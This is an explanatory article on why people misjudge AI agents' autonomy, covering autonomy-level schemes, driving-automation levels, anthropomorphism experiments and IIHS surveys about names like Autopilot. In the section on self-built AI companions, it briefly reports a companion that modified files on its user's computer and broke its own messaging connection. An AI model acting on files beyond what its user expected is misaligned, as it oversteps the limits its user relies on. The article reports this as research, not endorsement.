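# How users and operators misjudge an AI system's autonomy

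## What autonomy means and what counts as misjudging it

The autonomy of an AI system is the extent to which it operates without a person's involvement. A spam filter that sorts mail all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy. A program that drafts a reply and then waits for someone to press "send" has little, even if it writes well. People who work with such systems form beliefs about how autonomous they are, and this perceived autonomy can be too high or too low. A driver who expects a lane-keeping aid to do all the driving overestimates its autonomy. An office worker who expects an AI assistant to ask before sending an email, when it has already sent it, underestimates the assistant's autonomy.

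AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent's user is the person who gives it a request. Its operator is the business or developer that configures it and offers it to users. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. These participants also hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

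### Autonomy, agency and capability

Roboticists have long used "autonomy" to mean a machine's ability to run for a long time without a human controlling it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds on that usage and defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. That involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision.

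They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally. They use "intention" loosely to mean whatever prompts an action, so the word can apply to software whether or not software has intentions in the human sense. A system's agency grows with the tools and actions available to it. Capability is a third property, which developers usually measure as accuracy on benchmark tasks.

Agency and autonomy can differ widely. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through many sums without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Skill is also a poor guide to autonomy. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run alone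 on a simple, well-defined job.

Feng and colleagues count only the involvement of the user, meaning whoever issued the request, which may be another AI agent. The definition at the top of this section counts the involvement of any person, but not of other AI agents. The difference matters when a remote worker steers a system and the user does none of the work. Such a system is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition but barely autonomous by the one used here. Counting any person's involvement is better for judging beliefs about autonomy, because a user who thinks the software did the remote worker's work is factually wrong.

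### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at five levels of autonomy to show that autonomy can vary while everything else stays fixed. At every level, the agent has a model that can use a graphical interface, tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and a computer that it shares with the user. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the United States economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They name each level after the user's role.

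At level 1 the user is the "operator", which in this scheme means the person in charge, not the business that configures a system. The user breaks the request into steps and does the research. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers completions once the user has downloaded some data and opened a code editor. It carries out only what the user has invoked or approved.

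At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and the two divide the work. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading and summarising, keeps the hypotheses and data analysis, and decides what to do when the agent meets a paywall.

At level 3, the user is a consultant and may no longer be able to take over the work directly. The agent plans and executes, asks which areas of the literature deserve a closer look, and asks the user to check its references. The user can still comment, pause the agent and request changes.

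At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan but doesn't wait for comments, and it chooses the datasets itself. It asks the user only for what it cannot settle alone, such as a login, an access key for an analysis tool, or confirmation that the report should be a casual document in bullet points. That last request distinguishes level 4 from level 3, where the agent might ask what the user needs from the report instead of picking a format and asking for a yes or no.

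The level 5 user is an observer who submits the request and receives a finished report with code analysis and figures. Beyond that, the user can only read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch.

| Level | User's role | Controls the user must have | Example systems, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Planning; invoking or approving each action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
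| 2 | Collaborator | Taking over and handing back work; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Ways of giving rich feedback, beyond simple approval | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4 | Approver | Approving consequential actions; choosing which actions need approval | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | Emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The scheme is a proposal to designers, based on sketches of plausible behaviour rather than experiments with users. Real products may not fit neatly into one level. For example, an agent could consult its user at length over the plan, as at level 3, and then execute it as a level 4 agent would.

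### Earlier scales and the levels of driving automation

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, gave the field a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the human does everything with no computer assistance. At the next, the computer offers a full set of alternatives to choose from, and at the highest it decides and acts without regard to the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale because a single number doesn't show which part of a job the machine has taken over. They separated four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and let the degree of automation differ from stage to stage. A hospital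 system might collect and analyse scans unaided and leave every decision to a doctor. They also observed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can impose new demands for coordination on the person who remains. Someone who misjudges how much the machine does will therefore also misjudge what they still have to do themselves.

The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, sorts driving-automation features into levels 0 to 5 by who performs the driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching for events that call for a response. The contrast between levels 2 and 4 matters most for misjudgment. A level 2 feature steers and controls speed at the same time, but it cannot recognise some events, so the person in the driver's seat must supervise it at all times and remains the driver. A level 4 feature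 performs the whole task within defined conditions, such as a particular area or type of road. If something fails, or if those conditions are about to end, it brings the car to a safe state without help. The person aboard is a passenger and may be asleep. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, treats Waymo's cars as a current example of level 4. At level 3, the system does all the driving, but the person must take over on request.

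A higher SAE level does not mean better technology, because autonomy and capability are separate in vehicles, as they are in software. SAE notes that airport shuttles on fixed, enclosed tracks have met the definition of level 4 for decades. A level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

People can learn little about their own duties from the 2021 names, "partial driving automation" for level 2 and "high driving automation" for level 4. The September revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) rewrote the short descriptions to make the differences between levels clearer. Level 2 now has the phrase "continual driver supervision necessary", and level 4 has "human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these phrases are not the definitions.

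Only part of this carries over to AI agents. Driving is one task with a recognised fallback, which is to pull over and stop. An agent may be given tasks as different as a tax return and a database migration, and stopping halfway through the migration could do damage. The level numbers also mean different things. A passenger in a level 4 car need not respond to anything, whereas the user of a level 4 agent in the scheme of Feng and colleagues must still supply passwords and approve consequential actions. Someone who assumes "level 4" means the same for software as for cars will overestimate the software's autonomy.

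The scales for agents also differ from one another. Lassiter and Bent find that even "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. In defining the term, OpenAI emphasises that agents accomplish tasks independently on a person's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions, separate from learning, goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment, and consistency over time.

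*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a tool that organisations use to rate the risk of their own agents. It adopts the five user-role levels, then scores autonomy again on a three-step scale of human supervision. The two scores can conflict without anyone having misjudged the agent. For example, a level 2 agent that reads papers while its user works on something else is low risk on the first scale but medium on the second, where "low" requires a human in the loop for every action.

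### Autonomy as self-government

SAE International (2018) avoids the word "autonomous" for two reasons. First, the word used to describe systems that decide independently and self-sufficiently, but it had become a synonym for "automated", which obscured whether a vehicle relied on outside communication. Second, autonomy in law means the capacity for self-governance, which no driving system has, because even the most advanced run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. The advice has had little effect outside the profession. SAE Update (2022), the organisation's magazine, reported that engineers considered the term deprecated but the public had quickly adopted it.

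The older meaning of "autonomy" is self-government. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and it described cities that lived under their own laws long before anyone used it for machines. An autonomous being in this sense chooses its own goals.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to make a website load faster, and the agent works for six hours without human intervention. An engineer who measures autonomy by counting interventions calls the agent highly autonomous. A philosopher says it is not autonomous at all, because it did not choose its goal and could not have decided to care about something else. They agree about what happened but disagree about what "autonomous" means, so more observation would not settle their dispute.

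People misjudge autonomy when they confuse working without supervision with having goals. A manager who hears that a product is "autonomous", meaning that it runs unsupervised, may wrongly conclude that it has purposes of its own. Another may reason that software only ever follows instructions, and wrongly conclude that it will wait for one at each step. Of the two questions, the engineer's question of how much the system does without a person is the one people can answer from settings and records, so they can measure how far a belief about it is from the truth.

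### Four quantities under one word

The engineer's question still has four possible answers for the same system: the autonomy the developer designed it for, the autonomy its present settings permit after the operator and user have made their choices, the autonomy it exercises on a given occasion, and the autonomy it could handle reliably, which is how much it could do alone and still get right often enough.

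SAE's rules for assigning levels show several of these gaps, because an SAE level reflects only design intent. According to SAE International, no practical set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it. A feature designed for level 4 stays at level 4 on a test car even if a test driver supervises it throughout, though an observer judging by the supervision would place it at level 2. A feature designed for level 5 remains level 5 even after it encounters a road it cannot drive, so the designed level can exceed what the system reliably does. A car's level also depends on which feature the driver has engaged, since one car may offer level 1 cruise control, level 2 highway assistance, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 parking.

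Settings matter even more with AI agents, because an operator or a user can often change them in moments. An operator can withhold a tool or require an approval prompt, which is a request for a person to allow a specific action before the agent takes it. A user may be able to waive these prompts for a session. The surrounding software keeps an action log, which records what the agent then does by itself. Researchers have used such logs to measure how closely people supervise coding agents.

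Measuring how much an agent could handle reliably takes an experiment, and Feng and colleagues propose one called an assisted evaluation. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, the agent counts as level 5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks with the human involvement typical of level 4, such as approving and rejecting actions, then with the consultation typical of level 3, and so on down. The least involvement that gets the agent to the threshold determines its level.

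This would be informative, but the answer depends on the threshold and the tasks, and it does not measure autonomy as the test's proposers define it. An agent built to consult the user, but which happens to succeed when nobody answers, would score level 5 in the test, although its design belongs to level 3. The test measures how little help an agent needs, and a developer may have good reasons to make it consult the user more than that.

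### Scoring the error

With a scale and a quantity fixed, the misjudgment is a subtraction:

error = perceived level − actual level

A positive result means that the person overestimates the agent's autonomy, a negative one means that they underestimate it, and zero means that they are right. The "actual level" must match what the person's belief is about. If they wonder whether the agent will act before asking, it is the level the settings permit, and if they wonder whether to stop checking its work, it is the level the agent handles reliably. Suppose a company sets an agent to level 4, but the agent does good work only with the close collaboration of level 2. A user who believes it is at level 4 has an error of zero about its settings. If the same user also believes it can be trusted at level 4, their error about its reliability is +2.

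The sign of the error is more reliable than its size, because the step from collaborator to consultant may not equal the step from approver to observer. SAE International goes further with its own levels, calling them nominal and ruling out fractions such as 2.5. Averages can also hide errors. If one user is at +2 and another at −2, the average is zero even though both are wrong. A survey of perceived autonomy is therefore more informative if it reports how many people overestimate and how many underestimate.

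Suppose a firm offers the research agent to its analysts in two configurations, one at level 2 and one at level 4, with the same model and tools in both. Two analysts, Ines and Tom, each have a fixed idea of the agent. Ines thinks it works alone and returns only for approvals, which is level 4. Tom thinks it drafts a plan for him to edit and then shares the work with him, which is level 2.

| Configuration | Ines (perceives level 4) | Tom (perceives level 2) |
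|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | +2, overestimates | 0, correct |
| Level 4 | 0, correct | −2, underestimates |

In the level 2 configuration, Ines submits the request and goes to a meeting. The agent drafts a plan that leaves the data analysis to her and starts on its own share of the reading, so no one works on the analysis until she returns. In the level 4 configuration, Tom expects to edit the plan and choose the report's evidence himself. Instead, the agent displays the plan, carries on without waiting for his edits, and selects the datasets. It next contacts him to confirm the report's format.

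Neither analyst changed their mind between the two configurations, and the agent became no more or less skilled. Its benchmark score would be the same in both, so neither analyst could have used it to find out which belief was correct. Watching the agent work can also mislead. Suppose Ines gives the level 4 version a small job that involves no login, no access key and nothing consequential to approve. It finishes without contacting her. If she concludes that it never asks anyone for anything, she has moved her estimate to level 5, which is an error of +1, even though what she observed was accurate.

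## How human-like behaviour leads people to infer independence

Most people who use an AI agent never look at its settings or action log, so they judge its autonomy from what they can see, much of which is conversation. The agent answers in full sentences, calls itself "I", apologises for mistakes and may display its reasoning. People who behave this way have private goals and can act unprompted, and a user may assume the same of the agent. This assumption requires two inferences, from human-like behaviour to a mind and from a mind to independence. Psychologists have studied the first far more than the second.

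### Why people see minds in machines

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from anthropomorphic design, which means deliberately adding human-like cues such as names, voices and first-person language to a product. Because the observer makes the attribution, people can anthropomorphise a product even if its designers added no such cues.

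The best-known account of when people attribute human traits to nonhuman things is the three-factor theory that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo published in 2007. The first factor is knowledge: people know more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first when they meet something unfamiliar. They can correct that first impression if they know how the thing works, but otherwise they stay close to it. The second factor is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. Attributing intentions to an erratic machine gives its user a quick way to guess what it will do next. The third is the wish for company, which makes lonely people more likely to see an object as a companion.

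INSEAD Knowledge's *Could more human AI undermine trust* reports that people who do not understand how an AI reaches its conclusions are more likely to assume that it has agency. For example, when an agent stops halfway through a long task, a user who knows about its time limit concludes that it ran out of time, while a user who doesn't may wrongly conclude that it decided it had done enough. Language strengthens the impression of agency. As *LLMorphism* (2026) points out, for most of history open-ended, meaningful language came overwhelmingly from people, so treating a fluent speaker as a mind was a sensible rule of thumb.

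A separate line of research holds that people treat computers as social actors, automatically applying social habits to them whatever they believe about them. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, distinguish this unconscious response from anthropomorphism, which they treat as an intentional attribution. A user may thank a chatbot while being sure that it has no feelings, and may still expect it to wait for instructions. Such politeness is therefore weak evidence that the user thinks the chatbot is autonomous.

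Researchers who ask people directly about minds usually find that the answers vary along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency here means being able to make plans and carry them out, and experience means having sensations and feelings. The standard source is a survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), which had 2,040 respondents according to *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026). Respondents judged 13 entities, including a baby, God and a social robot. They placed the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and about level with a dead person on experience. Other researchers have found one dimension or three. None of these dimensions is the same as working without a person's involvement.

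People attribute little mind to current AI when they judge it from a short description. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, gave 975 people in the United States pictures and two-sentence descriptions drawn from a set of 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. To measure agency, they asked how far each entity could make plans, work towards goals and exercise self-control. The AI systems scored low to moderate. Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, scored highest among them, about the same as a chicken. On the capacity for pleasure and pain, ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. Contact with a system may raise such ratings. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both dimensions after seeing three short prompts with its answers.

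### Describing feelings raises perceived autonomy

Pauketat and colleagues tested the second inference, from mind to independence, beginning with three pilot studies. In the first, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience in their own words. They described autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each concept. For autonomy they chose self-control, free will, not depending on others, and being able to make choices and revise one's goals. For sentience they chose emotions and self-awareness, but also free will, so the two concepts already overlapped in people's minds before the experiments began. The third pilot tested the descriptions on 150 people.

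In four preregistered experiments that followed, 2,702 participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In the autonomous version, Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts independently of others. When a cool breeze lowers the room's temperature, it switches itself on, stops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. In the non-autonomous version, it stays off until someone turns it on. The sentient version of Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content for a long time, while the non-sentient version feels nothing.

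Participants then read about Corion's working day, in which a boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime. They rated its autonomy on six items, such as how much it can control itself and decide its own goals, each from 0 to 100. They rated its sentience on six similar items.

The first experiment varied only autonomy. Average perceived autonomy was 74.74 among people who read the autonomous description and 11.58 among the others. The autonomous description also raised perceived sentience by about 30 points (d = 1.30). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, and researchers commonly call 0.8 large. The second experiment varied only sentience, and the sentient description raised perceived autonomy by about 37 points (d = 1.64). Reading about Corion's feelings therefore raised the autonomy rating more than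 half as much as reading about its independence did.

The third and fourth experiments combined the descriptions, so participants read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth also removed the words "autonomy" and "sentience" from the materials, in case the labels had influenced people. For these two experiments, Pauketat and colleagues report partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

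| Experiment | Participants | Effect of a sentient description on perceived autonomy | Effect of an autonomous description on perceived sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Not tested | d = 1.30 |
| 2 | 256 | d = 1.64 | Not tested |
| 3 | 741 | Partial eta squared = .05 | Partial eta squared = .02 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Partial eta squared = .04 | Partial eta squared = .02 |

The asymmetry appears in every comparison. Its size is less certain, because the first two effects come from separate experiments and the two scales may not be equally sensitive. In a meta-analysis of all four experiments, sentience had larger effects than autonomy on average (d = 0.90 versus 0.70), but the analysis pooled seven kinds of reaction and did not test this asymmetry.

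The drop in effect size between the second experiment and the third matters more in practice. An effect of .05 corresponds to a d of roughly 0.4, about a quarter of the 1.64 found earlier. People in the second experiment had read nothing about Corion's autonomy and had to guess, while those in the third had read a plain statement of it. Telling people plainly what a system does on its own may therefore prevent much of the error, but not all of it. Even people who had read that Corion could never turn itself on rated it as somewhat more autonomous if it also had feelings.

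People's other reactions did not simply follow how autonomous they thought Corion was. Both descriptions made people attribute more mind to Corion and generally increased their moral concern for AI. The autonomous description made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that tested it, though the effects were small (d = 0.28 in the first). That description never changed their support for banning advanced AI. The sentient description increased that support in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and had no effect in the fourth.

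Corion's autonomy is also mostly the kind philosophers discuss. It abandons its assigned work for a subject that interests it, and participants rate whether it decides its own goals. A high rating is weak evidence of whether they would expect an office assistant to send an email without asking first. The experiments show that talk of feelings makes people expect an AI to govern itself, but not whether it also makes them think the AI needs less supervision.

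### The same words about a person and a robot

Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary working independence in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*. Phantom costs are the hidden drawbacks people imagine when an offer seems too generous. The researchers asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car from either a man called Tim or a robot called Salesbot, with a discount of about 5% or 85%. The autonomous seller set prices without consulting the manager, while the non-autonomous seller had to negotiate each price with the manager.

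Participants rated the seller's autonomy on three seven-point items. Sellers in the autonomous version scored 5.44 on average, compared with 3.81 for the others (d = 1.36). Human sellers scored 4.92 and robot sellers 4.34 (d = 0.48), although the descriptions of Tim, the human, and Salesbot, the robot, were almost identically worded. Studies have also found that people see AI teammates as less autonomous than human ones.

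The first difference probably overstates the effect of autonomy, because the descriptions also varied the seller's competence. The autonomous seller was "highly competent" and had sold more cars than anyone else at the dealership, while the other had "limited competence" and made the manager nervous. The ratings also partly measured competence, since one of the three items asked whether the seller had the skills to sell the car.

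The gap between Tim and Salesbot does not have this problem, since both came in the same versions. It suggests that people have a prior belief about how independent robots are and do not fully abandon it when a description contradicts it. Lebrun and colleagues note that this belief may be reasonable, because real robots are less autonomous than people. But if the description is accurate, participants either underestimated the robot or overestimated the man.

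Participants also inferred motives from independence. They rated the autonomous robot 0.88 points more self-interested than the supervised one, although the text gave it nothing to gain. They were more likely to suspect a seller of a hidden agenda if the seller was autonomous, and more likely to suspect the manager if it was not. Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, describes a similar choice for users of AI agents, who may see the agent as the source of an action or only as a channel for someone else's. In the car study, however, the seller's autonomy made no significant difference to whether people said they would buy.

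### Why vignettes cannot show the size of the error

Corion and Salesbot have only the autonomy that a few sentences describe. The experiments can show that a cue raises perceived autonomy by 37 points on a 100-point scale, but they can't measure how wrong participants are, because there is no correct score to compare their ratings with.

A cue that raises perceived autonomy might even make people more accurate. Suppose an agent runs at level 4, where it asks its user only for approvals, but most users think it runs at level 2, where it shares the work with them. If a friendlier voice raises their estimate to level 3, it halves their error. If the agent instead runs at level 2, the same voice makes their correct estimate wrong. The low ratings that Ladak and colleagues found make the first case plausible, at least for people with little experience of agents.

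Researchers could compare people's beliefs about a working system's independence with its settings and logs, but few have done so. Recent experiments that varied human-like features in a working chatbot measured other things. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji, an informal tone, varying response times and a warm manner. The least human-like had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual style. People rated the first as more human-like, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious. In a trust game played with money, they entrusted practically the same amount to both versions. None of the ten rating items measured how independently people thought the chatbot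 acted.

Rating scales may draw out beliefs that people would not otherwise have formed. In an earlier study from the same project, 75% of 1,100 people in ten countries called a chatbot at least somewhat conscious when asked to rate it. When asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People instead wrote about the flow of the conversation, how well the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied. The six questions about Corion's autonomy may have the same effect.

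*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied a chatbot's warmth, competence and empathy across more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people. Greater competence increased trust but did not make the chatbot seem more human. The study did not report whether people saw the chatbot as independent. *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) measured how listeners perceived the personality and credibility of two voice agents, but not their independence.

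There is an argument, but little evidence, that visible reasoning leads people to infer independence. Many models produce intermediate text before they answer, and some products show users this text or a summary of it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system look like a thinker, even though the text may not reflect how it reached its answer. They think this makes it conceivable for people to rely on the system's judgment, but that people will do so only if they also believe it knows more than they do. They did not test the argument with users.

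First-person language is common but just as neglected. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) found "I" and related pronouns far more often in GPT-4o's replies than other signs of personhood. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) identified 17 human-like behaviours in AI answers and grouped some of them, including expressions of intention and motivation, as "exercising autonomy and agency". A model can produce such sentences whatever its permissions are. Researchers could give two groups the same agent with the same settings, remove "I" from one group's version, and ask users which actions they expect the agent to take without asking first. They could then compare these predictions with the agent's action log.

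### Knowing how it works and still feeling a will

For the interview study *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day, and 22 adults chatted with it over about a month. Half said that it sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it kept asking questions. Day did have conversational goals, which another model had written and the participants had not seen. But it had little operational autonomy, since the participants decided when each chat began and ended, and Day could act only by sending messages.

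The researchers then showed participants these goals and the profiles Day had kept of them. Eleven looked back more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn. One had believed that Day noticed a reluctance to go deeper, but that version of Day never went deeper with anyone. Participants still said that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". The study cannot show which feature caused this impression, because it has no scale of perceived independence and Day's instructions made Day imitate a person, even claiming to have made coffee.

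People can experience an AI as a being even when they built the mechanisms behind its behaviour themselves. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. Nine regarded their companions as romantic partners. The women had added features such as long-term memory, tools and timers that activate the model when nobody has written to it. One said she knew AI had no consciousness but that hers felt like a being with a soul.

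Another interviewee had mentioned in passing that she regretted never attending a particular school. After a scheduled wake-up, her AI companion searched the school's website, which moved her. When the interviewer asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered the search, she said no. "Waking him up was programmed", she explained, but what he did next was "something he decided at that moment".

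Her distinction matches how such software works. Feng, Xiao and Shen also examined the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. In both kinds, code triggers the model, for example when a timer goes off, and the model generates what happens next. In a companion called pulse, the timer prompts the model to choose between exploring, creating something, contacting the user and resting. Even if the model rests, the software saves a note about the episode and includes it in later prompts. The companion can then talk about its afternoon, so it seems to the user to have had a day of its own.

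People can know how a machine works and still experience it as having a will, for several reasons. If social responses to machines are automatic, knowing the mechanism may not stop them, just as measuring two lines in an optical illusion does not make them look equal. Attributing aims to a system is also useful, because treating it as if it had beliefs and desires is often an easier way to predict its behaviour than working through its mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Finally, the builders saw a will in the part of the system's behaviour that their knowledge did not cover. The woman knew when the model would wake, but understanding the timer did not let her predict what the model would do.

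She was also partly right. Nobody told the companion to look up the school, so on that occasion it did act without a person's involvement. Her further belief that he "wanted" to is about self-government, and it can't be settled by checking a log. Someone can therefore overestimate a companion's inner life while being right about its operational autonomy. A reminder that it is "only an AI", which these women did not need, addresses the wrong belief.

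Participants could still be wrong about their companions' permissions. One participant's companion modified files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. She then restricted it to reading files. Others relied on informal agreements that their companions would consult them, but such an agreement holds only as long as the model follows it.

The interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, because the ten women came from one social media platform and had chosen to build companions. The researchers also did not check the women's accounts of their own systems. Users of a work assistant may feel nothing similar, even if it runs on the same kind of timer. They are more likely to share the difficulty of judging a system's restraint from conversation. In the companion Miru, code checks whether the user has recently been active before delivering a message. In dylan-heartbeat,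 another companion, whatever the model writes goes to the user's phone unless the model produces a specific marker for taking no action. Either companion might stay silent all afternoon, and a user would have to read the code to learn whether anything had required it to.

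## How product names and marketing change what people expect

Most users get their first idea of how autonomous a system is from its name and advertising, often before they use it. This is easy to study in cars because carmakers sell level 2 driving features under very different names. Drivers must supervise all of these features, so researchers can compare people's beliefs with a correct answer, which they could not do in the experiments on the fictional Corion and Salesbot.

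### What drivers infer from a name alone

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, tested the names of five level 2 systems on the American public. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes the 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, and judged whether various activities would be safe while the system was on. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the drivers weren't told the car's brand or anything else about the system. Since only the name varied, the survey worked as an experiment on the effect of names.

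Of survey respondents asked about Tesla's Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, 27% for both Cadillac's Super Cruise and BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and 21% for Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist. Autopilot also had the highest share of respondents who considered each of the other activities safe, including reading and texting. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

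The other four names differed much less from one another, so most of the evidence that names matter comes from "Autopilot". Tesla had used that name since 2014, and fatal crashes with Autopilot switched on had been in the news. Some respondents probably recognised the name without hearing the brand, in which case the 48% reflects Tesla's reputation as well as the word itself.

Willingness to let go of the wheel is also an imperfect measure of error, because Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving under certain conditions, with a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead. People who thought hands-off driving was safe with Super Cruise therefore had a view closer to its design than those who didn't. The answers about reading and napping are better evidence of overestimation, because no level 2 system permits either.

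*Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation* describes a similar test with general terms instead of product names. For each of 13 terms, drivers rated who was responsible for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring, on a scale from 1 (entirely the human) to 7 (entirely the vehicle). Several terms implied a division of work that did not match their technical definitions. The separate rating for monitoring is useful because a driver can understand from a term what the car does but still misjudge what they must do themselves.

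### Tesla's objection

Tesla replied that the IIHS survey did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot, and that if IIHS disliked the name "Autopilot", it presumably disliked "Automobile" too. IIHS answered that it had wanted to know how the general public interprets the names. The Mercury News reported both responses in *Study: Tesla Autopilot misleading, overestimated more than similar technology* (2019).

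Tesla was right about the sample. Only 9% to 20% of respondents said they had any given crash-avoidance technology, and fewer had driven a car with a level 2 system available. The survey therefore cannot show what owners believe, but it does show what people may expect the first time they borrow or rent such a car, when they have the least information besides the system's name.

Tesla commissioned a survey of owners in 2016 in response to German regulators who called the name "Autopilot" misleading, as Korosec (2016) reported in *Tesla to Germany*. In that survey, puls Marktforschung's *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot* (2016), 98% of 675 German Tesla owners said they understood that the driver must maintain control at all times. Only 7% said the name had made them believe that the car was fully autonomous.

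The order of the questions makes that 7% hard to trust. The question about the name came last, after several that repeated Tesla's warnings, including one that quoted the instruction to keep both hands on the wheel, so owners had just read the correct answer. Owners who had been misled by the name may also have been unwilling to admit it or unaware of it. One of the quoted warnings compared the feature to an aircraft's autopilot, which leaves the pilot responsible. Many of the Americans in the IIHS survey evidently did not understand the word that way, though it is a fair reading.

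### What regular users say

IIHS later surveyed 604 people who regularly used Super Cruise, Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist in 2021 (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*). It published the main results in 2022, before the paper appeared. When asked whether they ever felt comfortable letting the vehicle drive itself without their supervision, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said yes.

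Among those who said yes, 95% of Super Cruise users, 79% of ProPILOT Assist users and 75% of Autopilot users named free-flowing motorway traffic as a setting they had in mind. A driver who stops watching the road on a motorway is treating a level 2 system as at least level 3, an error of +1 or more, even if they do not think the car can drive itself everywhere.

Many users also thought the system made distraction safe. The share of Super Cruise users who considered texting safe rose from 2% with the system off to 60% with it on. The share rose from 3% to 32% among Autopilot users and from 2% to 14% among ProPILOT Assist users.

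A driver may know that Tesla requires supervision and still feel comfortable because they think the car manages well without it. Beliefs about how much autonomy a product permits can differ from beliefs about how much it can handle reliably. The German and American results could therefore both be accurate, since the German owners reported what they were supposed to do and the American owners reported what they felt able to do.

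### Names, design and experience as separate causes

The two IIHS surveys rank the same three systems differently.

| System | Public: hands-off driving is safe (2018) | Regular users: comfortable without supervising (2021) | Designed for hands-free driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% | No |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 12% | No |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 53% | Yes, under certain conditions |

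The percentages in the two middle columns measure different things, so only the order of the products is comparable. Super Cruise moved from last to first, but the order should have stayed roughly the same if names were the main cause of owners' beliefs. Autopilot stayed ahead of ProPILOT Assist, as expected from their names, but those two products and their owners also differ in other ways.

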